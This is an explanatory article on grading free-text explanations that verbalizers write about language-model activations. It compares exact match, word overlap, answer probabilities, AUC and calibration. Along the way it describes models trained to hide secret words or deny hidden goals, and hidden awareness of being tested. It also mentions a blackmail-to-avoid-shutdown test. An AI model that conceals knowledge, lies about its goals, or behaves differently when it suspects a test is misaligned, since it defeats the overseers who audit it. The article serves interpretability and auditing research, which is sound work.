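# Scoring free-text explanations of activations: exact match, LLM judges and simulation-based metrics

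## What a verbalizer produces and what there is to score

A verbalizer is a language model that receives the internal activations of another language model and writes ordinary sentences about them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have built several kinds since 2024. The sentences are useful because people cannot read the activations themselves, which are lists of several thousand numbers. They may also reveal something that the model under study never puts in its output, such as a secret it has learned to keep or a suspicion that it is being tested. But language models can write plausible sentences about almost anything, so a verbalizer's sentences have to be graded. The available grading methods measure different things and sometimes rank different verbalizers first.

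The target model is the model under study. It reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Each layer updates a token's vector using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to predict what comes next. The activation at the end of a sentence can therefore contain a lot of information about the whole sentence, and sometimes about what the model is going to write. The source text is the text the target model was processing when it produced the activation.

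### How an activation gets into a second model

The verbalizer takes in the activation through a gap in its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a typical procedure. They run the target model on the source text and save its vectors from one layer. They then write a prompt for the verbalizer that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved vector (a plain question mark) and a question, for example whether the text is positive in sentiment. The verbalizer begins to process this prompt in the normal way. After its second layer, the software changes the vector at each placeholder:

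h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the verbalizer's own vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so that activations from different layers have the same scale. The verbalizer then computes as usual and writes its answer token by token. Other methods overwrite h instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues add because, when they tried overwriting at this layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

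The verbalizer does not receive the source text, so its words can come from the activation, the question or what it learned in its own training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Patchscopes* that the computation after the activation is inserted can add information that the activation did not hold.

### Four families of verbalizer

Patchscopes, the method of that paper, needs no training. In one version the prompt lists a few names with a short description after each, then ends in a placeholder, and the model fills in a description of whatever vector the researcher puts there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. From the first two layers the output was "Country in the United Kingdom". From layer 4 it described a royal title, and from layer 6 it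 named Diana herself, with her dates. They read this as the target model gradually working earlier words into the vector of the last one. SelfIE, also from 2024, likewise puts the vector of a single token into an interpretation prompt, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

A model that hasn't been trained to read another layer's vector in such a place may write nonsense. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents LatentQA as the solution. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers, much as other researchers train models on questions about images. A commercial language model writes an instruction that gives the target model some trait, such as talking like a pirate, along with a question and its answer. The target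 model receives the instruction, and the verbalizer learns to give that answer from the resulting activations.

An activation oracle is a LatentQA model trained on a broader set of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples: 64,000 from the LatentQA data, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about short texts, and 600,000 in which the oracle had to predict the words just before or just after the activation. They train each oracle on one model, then apply it to fine-tuned versions of that model (given some further training on special data) that were not used to train the oracle. The oracle's answers are usually short. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong, and its answers sound confident even then because the training does not teach it to express uncertainty.

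Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a verbalizer together with a reconstructor, a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The prompt is always the same request for four or five snippets describing the activation, and the verbalizer responds with a few dense paragraphs on genre, topic, likely next words and so on. The reward does not require these paragraphs to be true or even readable. They are readable because the verbalizer is first trained on summaries written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty then keeps it close to its earlier style.

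### Short answers and open descriptions

For grading, the verbalizer's family matters less than the form of its output. When asked "What is the secret word in this text?", an oracle returns something close to a single claim, which a grader can compare with a single word. An NLA returns a dozen claims of varying importance, and the grader must first decide which of them count. This difference between the families is not strict, since Karvonen and colleagues also asked their oracle to describe what is happening in a text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLA verbalizers some further training to answer questions.

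An example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how awkward an open description can be to score. The source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation first calls him Kristopher Ellis, then gives his last name as Scott Gellell, then calls him Tracy Ellzell. These names are all wrong and contradict one another, but the explanation correctly conveys that the sentence reveals someone's real name, which is most of what the sentence does. Whether the explanation deserves a zero depends on what the grader wants to measure.

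Short answers also have a weakness, because the question itself hints at the answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the model had inferred that the user was Russian, because the oracle could have guessed from the question. They also found that simply rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about ten per cent in either direction.

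### Where a reference answer comes from

Most grading needs a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct. The easiest source for one is the source text, which the researcher always has. If an explanation mentions a king, the grader can check whether the text mentions one too. This works for any text and needs no preparation, but it tests for information the researcher could have learned by reading the text. A verbalizer might also do well through text inversion, which means recovering the source text from the activation and answering from that.

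A strict check against the source text can also penalize the claims that make verbalizers useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. By the end of that line, the NLA explanation already mentioned rabbits. The source text up to that point doesn't mention them, so a strict check would mark the claim as unsupported. But the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. When the researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference between them, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts. Lek and colleagues say their own source-text check does not assess how well an explanation describes the model's internal computation.

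A second way is to plant the answer by fine-tuning. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made twenty "taboo" models. Each is a copy of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without saying it. Another language model wrote the training conversations, which were three to five exchanges long and had the user guess wrongly or ask for more hints. The researchers discarded any conversation that contained the secret word or a variant such as "moons", so the target model had to learn the word from the hints. The model that hides "moon" calls itself "a solitary traveler in the night sky" and mentions that it waxes and wanes. None of the twenty models ever revealed its word when asked for it directly.

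The reference answer here is a single known word, which is easy to score against, but the hints often give it away. A separate language model that read only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten tries for 95 per cent of the taboo models, so an activation taken in the middle of a hint proves little about hidden knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues, who use a later set of taboo models, avoid this by taking activations from prompts that only ask for the word. A secret in the model's weights may also be absent from the particular activation that the verbalizer receives, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of the verbalizer.

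PersonaQA, which Li and colleagues introduced, plants biographies instead of a word. They invent people, give each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tune the target model on texts about them. The prompt then contains only the person's name. In the plain version the attributes fit the name, so a verbalizer can score points by guessing from stereotypes. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the same attributes at random, and PersonaQA-Fantasy invents the attributes too. In the version rebuilt by Karvonen and colleagues, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, Ahmed Hassan is an Egyptian who likes koshari before shuffling and an Italian who likes jollof rice afterwards, so guessing from his name gives the wrong answers. But the planted knowledge was brittle. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these people with over 80 per cent accuracy,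 but managed only about 55 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50. It is unclear how much of the planted knowledge even a perfect verbalizer could find in the activations.

The target model's behaviour supplies a reference answer without any planting. Lek and colleagues show an explanation to a reader model, which does not see the source text, and ask it whether the target model went on to answer, refuse or request clarification. In another test, the reader picks the real continuation from ten candidates. The correct answers are known because the target model's behaviour is recorded, but the record does not establish why the model behaved that way. A model can refuse for many reasons, so an explanation that lets a reader predict the refusal may still give the wrong reason.

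Some claims have no reference answer. Anthropic tests whether its models will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that they cannot check whether the model believed this, because its belief is unobservable. They rely on indirect evidence instead. For example, such explanations should be more common on test transcripts than in real use, and rarer when the test prompts are more realistic, and the results broadly matched both predictions.

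*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this shows only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, not that the verbalizer describes that state correctly. The objection seems right, and it is troubling because the main reason for wanting such a tool is to learn about hidden beliefs and aims. The paper proposes treating the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate to expect in the rest. Another response is to build more cases with known answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) do this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with auditing tasks, which test, among other things, whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled the target model.

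### Correct, informative, faithful

A score can support three claims about an explanation, and papers do not always make clear which. An explanation is correct if it agrees with the reference answer. It is informative if it rules out possibilities, so that a reader can predict something they could not have predicted before. It is faithful if its content comes from the activation rather than from the question or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

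An explanation can be correct, informative or faithful without being all three. In a summary of the activation oracle work, Anthropic describes a hypothetical target model that represents several clues that a user is Irish but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and report it. The report would be correct and informative, but unfaithful because the target model had not reached that conclusion. If a target model instead represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, an explanation that reports the mistake is faithful, but a grader that checks it against real-world facts will mark it wrong. Explanations can also be informative but largely incorrect, as Lek and colleagues often found with the NLAs that Anthropic has released. A reader model could answer most questions from the explanations, although the source text did not support most of their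 claims.

### Four explanations of one activation

The following example is constructed, and no verbalizer wrote these sentences. A taboo model hides the word "moon". A user demands the word, and the researcher takes the activation just before the model starts its reply. The researcher then asks for the secret word, and four verbalizers answer:

(A) "The secret word is moon."

(B) "The word names Earth's natural satellite."

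(C) "Possible words are sun, star, moon, ship and snow."

(D) "This is a word game with a hidden common noun."

None of the four is false. (B) does not contain the word "moon", (C) contains it once alongside four wrong candidates, and (D) is true of all twenty taboo models.

To calculate how informative they are, suppose that a reader knows the list of 1,000 common nouns from which Cywiński and colleagues drew their secret words, and thinks every noun on it equally likely. (A) leaves one candidate, so it gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. (B) gives the same amount to anyone who knows what the Earth's satellite is called. (C) leaves five candidates if the reader trusts it, and gives log₂ (1,000/5), or about 7.6 bits, if the reader thinks those five equally likely. (D) leaves all 1,000 candidates, so it gives no information.

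A reader can't tell from the four sentences whether any of them is faithful. A verbalizer could write (D) from the question alone, since the question already mentions a secret word. Even (A) might be correct only by chance, because a verbalizer might answer "moon" to every question about secret words. To find out, the researcher would have to put in an activation from a model that hides a different word and see whether the answer changes.

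## Exact match, keyword hits and word overlap

The simplest way to grade an explanation is to run a short program that searches it for the reference answer. This needs no second language model, gives the same grade every time, and lets anyone with the saved explanations recompute the score. But because string comparison ignores meaning, it can reject a correct explanation that uses different words from the reference answer (a false miss) or accept one that contains the right words but is wrong or makes no definite claim (a false hit). Researchers usually loosen a matching rule to remove false misses, which adds false hits.

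### From equal strings to shared stems

The strictest rule requires the whole output to equal the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the answer is "moon", the output "The secret word is moon" fails. This rule suits a model that fills a gap with a word or two. Li and colleagues used a similar rule to check that their fine-tuned target models had learned the invented biographies of PersonaQA-Fantasy. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "is from", and compared the tokens it added with the correct ones, ignoring case. But verbalizers tend to answer in sentences, so most would fail the strict rule almost every time.

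Li and colleagues followed earlier work and let each verbalizer write up to 20 tokens. An answer was correct if the reference appeared anywhere in those tokens, again ignoring case. They applied this rule to PersonaQA and to a set of everyday facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, currency and dollar. The rule also counts matches inside longer words. Patchscopes scored slightly above zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy with Ministral 8B, an open model from Mistral, although lucky guesses are very unlikely on that dataset. Li and colleagues traced the score to an output that contained the answer inside a longer word.

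A whole-word rule prevents this. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use NLAs to describe how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, and their test cases include taboo models. They require a one-word target to appear as a whole word, so "dancer" does not count for "dance". A drawback is that "dances" and "dancing" don't count either. A target of several words only has to appear as a substring.

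A program can recover those forms by stripping endings such as -s and -ing from both texts before comparing them, which is called stemming. "Dances" and "dancing" then reduce to the same stem as "dance". Irregular forms still fail, since stripping an ending does not turn "leaves" into "leaf", and a careless version reduces "king" to "k". Stemming does not help with compounds either. If a taboo model's hidden word is "moon" and the verbalizer outputs "moonlight", a substring rule gives full credit, while the whole-word and stemming rules give none. Neither grade is quite right, because "moonlight" is the wrong word but probably reflects some information about the right one.

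### How the activation oracle study scored its answers

Karvonen and colleagues count a PersonaQA response as correct if it contains the right attribute, ignoring case. They give this rule in an appendix and mention no length limit. For about ten attributes with common alternative names, they also accept equivalents, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey", "Catan" or "Settlers" for "Settlers of Catan", and "USA", "US" or "America" for "United States". By this rule, the fully trained oracles for three open models found about 14 per cent of the attributes, compared with about 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 found 35 per cent.

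The list of equivalents removes some obvious false misses but adds false hits. "Hockey" matches field hockey, and "America" matches South America. "US" is the riskiest entry, because a search that ignores case and word boundaries will find it in "Russia" and "Australia". The appendix does not specify whether the program matches only whole words. The effect on the total is probably small, since these entries concern only a few attributes.

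The matching rule for taboo is harder to establish. The main text reports only that the researchers asked the oracle one direct question and checked whether the answer was correct. The appendix gives the prompt for the target model ("This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?") and the question for the oracle, but no matching rule. The researchers probably checked whether the answer contained the word, because the oracles tend to reply in full sentences. The paper doesn't specify whether "moons", or a list of five candidates, would count as correct.

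Karvonen and colleagues' headline comparison is 21 per cent accuracy on taboo against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, a figure they took from Cywiński and colleagues' published results. If the two groups matched words differently, some of the gap comes from the matching rules, but those alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

In a third task, the target model has to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The scoring is designed for a phrase of three to five words, but the oracle often put the phrase in a longer sentence, so Karvonen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extract the phrase from each answer before they scored it. This removes the extra words, but the grading again depends on a language model, which can make mistakes in the extraction.

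### Right answers that miss and wrong answers that hit

Wordy answers are a bigger problem when there is a length limit. Li and colleagues point out that their 20-token cut-off works against the baselines in which an ordinary chat model answers from text instead of activations, because the model may run out of tokens before it gets to the answer. In the plain version of PersonaQA, where a person's name suggests the country, the LatentQA verbalizer scored 1.00 on country, while Ministral scored 0.03 when it answered from the text. Li and colleagues explain that most of Ministral's responses were refusals or chatty replies that ran past the limit. The 97-point difference therefore reflects answering style more than what either model could work out from the name.

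Verbalizers run into the limit too. One item concerned a battalion that had conceded a place called Pho Lai, and the correct country was Vietnam. The LatentQA verbalizer restated the question and broke off at "to the VPA is the", so it is unclear whether "Vietnam" would have followed.

The limit is meant to prevent long outputs from being marked correct just because they list many names. Asked which company had developed a Sony product, Patchscopes produced a rambling text that named Sony, then Microsoft, then Nintendo. Without a limit, that text would count as correct for products from all three companies.

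A short output can mention an answer only to reject it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues put wrong suggestions into their questions to see whether the verbalizer would accept them. One reply was that New Zealand's currency is "actually the New Zealand dollar, not the Forint". A search for "dollar" correctly marks this reply as right, but a search for "forint" would also find a match, so the same sentence would pass as an answer about Hungary. Reference answers with the wrong level of detail also cause errors. If the reference is just "dollar", a verbalizer that names the Australian dollar as the currency of the United States would be marked right. A verbalizer that gave the Balearic Islands as paella's country of origin was marked wrong because the reference was "Spain".

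Keyword counts need more care with NLA explanations, which mention many things in passing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a count to study an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes switched languages. They searched the explanations from five conversations, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and Russian was not the only language mentioned early. A keyword search can't distinguish a claim that the user is a native Russian speaker from a remark about something Russian, and the prompt in the Russian case did contain the word "vodka". But the explanations mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared in the text, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

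Blasi Núñez and colleagues also count other words, to guard against incidental mentions. They tested whether an NLA can describe sums of activations, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", gave the result to the verbalizer and searched its explanation for "queen". Across four target models and about 30,000 analogies, the target word appeared in 80 to 87 per cent of explanations when they took the activations at the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The word in the place of "woman" appeared in 45 to 78 per cent, so the verbalizer may have been describing that word and reached the target by association. To test this, they looked only at analogies where the explanation of that word alone had never mentioned the target. The combined activation still produced the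 target 77 to 82 per cent of the time, so association is unlikely to account for most of the hits.

### One hit in many tries

Some methods produce many outputs for each activation. With Patchscopes, researchers can insert an activation at any layer of the verbalizer, but they don't know in advance which will work best. Li and colleagues followed the usual procedure of inserting each activation into every layer, which gave 32 outputs with Llama 3.1 8B, and scored a hit if any of them contained the answer. They did this for activations from each of 15 layers of the target model and averaged the results. The LatentQA verbalizer had only one output per question and layer.

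Suppose that each output has a 10 per cent chance of containing the right answer by luck. If the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one of them is a hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

where p is the chance for one output and n is the number of outputs. A verbalizer that knows nothing would score 97 per cent.

In practice, the 32 outputs are not independent, because they all come from the same activation, prompt and model, and inserting a vector at one layer often has much the same effect as inserting it at the next. A model with no useful information also tends to repeat certain guesses. If it outputs "football" every time, the 32 outputs contain only one guess, and the chance of a lucky hit stays at 10 per cent. The true chance lies between 10 per cent and the figure for independent outputs, depending on how many different guesses the outputs contain and how many answers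 are plausible.

Results on PersonaQA-Shuffled show this effect. Patchscopes scored 0.24 on favourite sport and 0.27 on favourite board game, while the LatentQA verbalizer scored 0.08 and 0.01. On food and drink, Patchscopes scored at most 0.01. Li and colleagues suspected that the higher scores were luck, because there are few well-known sports and board games but many dishes. They sampled 32 answers from a Llama model that received no activations, applied the same rule, and got 0.19 on both sport and board game. Guessing can therefore account for most of Patchscopes' sport and board game scores. If the outputs were independent and every question equally hard, each output would need less than a 1 per cent chance of matching the answer to produce a score of 0.24.

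The remaining five to eight points could be a real signal, but Li and colleagues attribute them to the chat model's wordiness. Patchscopes scores also vary a good deal for technical reasons. When they reran the everyday facts one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

Counting any hit can be reasonable if the question is whether an activation contains a piece of information at all, because one layer that brings it out is enough. Having many candidates also helps an auditor who can test each one, for instance by trying it as a password. But an auditor who can't test them has 32 outputs and no way to tell which is right. The same caution applies to the score of the model that guessed taboo words from the hints alone, since it had ten tries at each word.

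Blasi Núñez and colleagues define two hit rates, one for each situation:

HR = (1 / (|Z| · K)) · Σ_z Σ_k m(v_k(z), W)

HR_any = (1 / |Z|) · Σ_z max_k m(v_k(z), W)

Z is the set of vectors to explain, K is the number of explanations sampled for each vector (normally four), and v_k(z) is the k-th explanation of vector z. W is the set of acceptable target words, and m is 1 if the explanation contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. HR is the share of individual explanations that contain a target word. HR_any is the share of vectors for which an auditor who reads all K explanations will see a target word.

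HR and HR_any can differ widely. With four explanations per vector, an HR of 0.25 could mean that the verbalizer produces the word every time for a quarter of the vectors and never for the rest, which makes HR_any 0.25 as well. It could also mean that the verbalizer produces the word once in four tries for every vector, which makes HR_any 1. The first verbalizer is reliable on some activations and the second on none, so an auditor would want both numbers.

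### Word overlap

Checking whether an explanation contains the reference answer makes little sense when that answer is a whole sentence, because hardly any explanation will repeat it word for word. The usual alternative is to measure how much wording the two texts share. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does this for 1,500 questions about short texts. Some ask for a fact, such as who directed a film, and others ask for the gist, tone or subject of the text. The method uses one verbalizer for several target models, with a small trained adapter that translates each model's activations.

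Token F1 is the simplest of its scores. Precision, P, is the share of the explanation's tokens that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the explanation. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Padding lowers precision and omissions lower recall, so an explanation must avoid both to score well. ROUGE-L is similar, but counts only the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

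chrF++ compares smaller pieces. It looks at sequences of one to six characters and of one or two words, and works out precision and recall for each length. P is then the mean of the average character precision and the average word precision, and R is the same for recall. The final score is

chrF++ = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight, so extra words lower the score less than they do in token F1. Matching character sequences also gives partial credit for related forms without stemming, since "dancing" and "dance" share "danc".

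These scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, as two examples in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* show. For a question about which part of Osaka a place is in, the verbalizer output "the Kita-ku district" when the correct answer was Nishinari-ku. It still got a ROUGE-L of 0.33, because both names end in "ku", the Japanese word for a ward. For a question about what type of church an organization belongs to, the verbalizer's correct answer, "Catholic church", scored only 0.40, because the reference was the longer phrase "a Latin Church diocese of the Catholic Church".

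Longer answers can score even higher while being wrong. For a text about growing demand for solid-state drives, the verbalizer described growing demand for measuring instruments. This description scored 0.77 because most of the sentence around the wrong subject matched, and the paper lists it among the best examples in its category. In another case, the reference was that Syria withdrew its security forces from parts of Lebanon, and the verbalizer wrote that Lebanese forces were entering a refugee camp. The two sentences share five words ("security", "forces", "in", "the" and "to"), which gives a token F1 of 0.23 if every word counts. The method's average over all 1,500 questions, on activations from the open model Qwen3-4B, was 0.26.

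An average of 0.26 is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It could come from a verbalizer that is completely right a quarter of the time, or from one that writes sentences of the right kind about the wrong events. Comparisons between methods are more informative, but the size of the gap depends on the metric. On the same activations, SelfIE got a token F1 of 0.07 and a chrF++ of 0.12, while the new method got 0.26 on both. The new method's score is more than 3.5 times SelfIE's on token F1 but only about twice as high on chrF++, probably because any two English texts share many short character sequences, so even an irrelevant explanation gets some chrF++ credit.

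Token F1, by contrast, gives a long explanation a low score even when it contains the correct short fact. If the reference is a single word and a 50-word explanation contains it, recall is 1 and precision is 0.02, so the score is about 0.04. SelfIE and Patchscopes both averaged about 0.02 on the fact questions, but we can't tell from these averages how often either method named the right fact.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also reports BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that reflects its context, and the score pairs every token with the most similar one in the other text. But words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors even when they mean different things, so BERTScore may do little to distinguish "Democratic" from "Republican", which the verbalizer did confuse.

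### Grading the four explanations

The four constructed explanations of the taboo model whose secret word is "moon" show how these rules differ. (A) names the word, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun. The overlap scores below ignore case, spaces and punctuation, and chrF++ uses only the sequence lengths that fit into the word "moon".

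| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole string equals "moon" | miss | miss | miss | miss |
| "moon" in the first 20 tokens | hit | miss | hit | miss |
| "moon" as a whole word | hit | miss | hit | miss |
| Whole word, ignoring -s and -ing | hit | miss | hit | miss |
| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| chrF++ | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If one verbalizer had written all four about the same activation, its HR would be 0.5 and its HR_any would be 1.

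(B) is as informative as (A), but no rule scores it as a hit, and chrF++ puts it below the uninformative (D). (D) scores higher because "common" happens to contain "mo" and "on". (C) gets the same credit as (A) under every rule that searches for the word, despite its wrong candidates.

The overlap scores do place (A) above (C), but only because (A) is shorter. If the verbalizer had written "I think that the secret word here is moon", which is nine words long like (C), its token F1 would also have been 0.20.

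## Fixed answer options, answer probabilities and repeated sampling

Word matching is unreliable because a verbalizer can phrase a right answer in many ways. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the possible answers, either with a yes-or-no question or a list of candidates. A program then only has to check which option the verbalizer output, or how much probability it assigned to each.

Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracles yes-or-no questions on seven tasks left out of training, such as judging whether a headline is about China. They made "Yes" the correct answer about half the time, so an oracle that always gives the same answer scores about 50 per cent.

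### Reading the probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If the verbalizer answers "No", the probability of "No" may have been 51 per cent or 99 per cent. A grader with access to the model can read the probabilities and ignore every token except the options. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with models that deny having a hidden goal. An oracle receives activations from the denial and has to say whether the model answered truthfully. The score is

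s = P(No) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

so a value near 1 marks the denial as a probable lie.

The order of the options can affect the probabilities too. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the two options swapped. Each time they subtracted the logit for "deployment" from the logit for "evaluation", then averaged the two differences. If the activation contributes t to the difference and being listed first contributes b, the two differences are t + b and t − b, which average to t.

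### Accuracy and AUC

The grader needs a threshold, normally 0.5, to turn a probability into a yes or a no. Accuracy is the share of cases that fall on the correct side of the threshold. A verbalizer can have low accuracy even if its probabilities contain useful information.

Suppose a verbalizer answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a reply is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. The probability of "Yes" is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 for three sycophantic replies, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for three other replies. All six values are below 0.5, so the verbalizer always answers "No" and its accuracy is 3/6, or 0.50. But the sycophantic replies mostly have higher values, and a threshold of 0.25 would classify five of the six replies correctly.

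The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this ordering without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases that the grader flags against the share of false cases it flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the chance that a random true case has a higher score than a random false one:

AUC = (1 / (n₁ · n₀)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [sᵢ > sⱼ]

Here i runs over the n₁ true cases and j over the n₀ false ones. The bracket is 1 if the true case scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ for a tie. In the example, the true case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.15 against 0.20), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5.

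Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a real case of this while building AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question, but the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits still separated positive from negative cases well.

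This result changes how to read an earlier negative finding. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) reported that an oracle could not reliably tell sycophantic reasoning from ordinary reasoning. Bauer and colleagues call the near-chance performance "largely a calibration artifact" in their paper, but in their blog post, also titled *Building better activation oracles*, they say only that the default answer was "part of the problem". The blog post's wording seems safer, because the earlier experiment also measured AUC, and the oracle reached only 0.60 when it received the whole reply. However, that figure came from ten prompts of each kind, too few to establish much either way.

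Answer probabilities don't always reveal a hidden ability. In *Telling FIBS*, the oracle separated lies from honest denials with an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00, depending on the target model. Donnelly and colleagues also used AUC, but their oracles did not consistently beat chance. They had trained the target model to put § in its reply whenever it recognized a test, which gave them a reference answer for each reply.

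AUC also doesn't provide a threshold, which an auditor needs to decide whether to flag a particular reply. Finding a good threshold requires cases with known answers.

### The wording of the question

A small change in wording can move all the probabilities up or down together. According to the AObench blog post, accuracy can easily change by 20 percentage points between "Is this sycophantic?" and "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?", while AUC stays fairly stable. One would expect this if rewording mostly shifts the scores without reordering them.

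Other changes alter what the question asks. The shifts of about ten per cent that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in their own oracles came from rewordings such as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question is easier to answer because it suggests a specific reason.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured the effect of question wording on the same activations. The target model, Qwen3-8B, was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It nearly always recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. To check that the oracle worked, Jo gave it activations from the words in which the model recommended walking, taken from 16 replies. The oracle identified the recommendation in 2 of the 16 when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked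 "What is the model recommending?" and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

The oracle answers a two-option question even when the activation has nothing to do with either option. So Jo asked the walk-or-drive question about activations from unrelated prompts, including recipes and philosophy. The oracle said "drive" in 19 of 23 clear answers. At that rate, about 3 of the 16 replies would have been "walk" by default, so the 11 "walk" replies are good evidence that the oracle used the activations. "Drive" replies would have been weak evidence. The samples are small, but this check is easy to run and any test with fixed options could include it.

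Published scores may also come from favourable wordings. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task, chose the better one on a separate set of validation prompts, and reported its score. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't choose between questions this way.

### Scoring a list of candidates

With more than two options, the grader can force the verbalizer to "write" each candidate in turn and record how probable it was. For a candidate w made of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the calculation is

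S(w) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | question, activation, earlier tokens of w)

P(w) = exp S(w) / Σ_c exp S(c)

where c runs over all the candidates. The candidate with the highest P(w) is the answer, and P(w) is the confidence in it.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared this method with four others on taboo models. They used four oracles based on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. For each method and oracle, they combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle into 6,000 samples.

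The other four methods let the oracle answer freely and differ in how they measure confidence. The first uses the probability of the word the oracle wrote. The second samples twenty answers and uses the share that agree with the most common one. In the third, the oracle states its confidence from 0 to 100. The fourth prompts the oracle for a label from "very low" to "very high" but uses the probabilities of the labels instead of having the oracle write one.

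The researchers wanted to know whether an auditor could take the confidence at face value, so that answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect. They also report AUC, but here it is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

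| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 samples (temperature 1) | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Number stated by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
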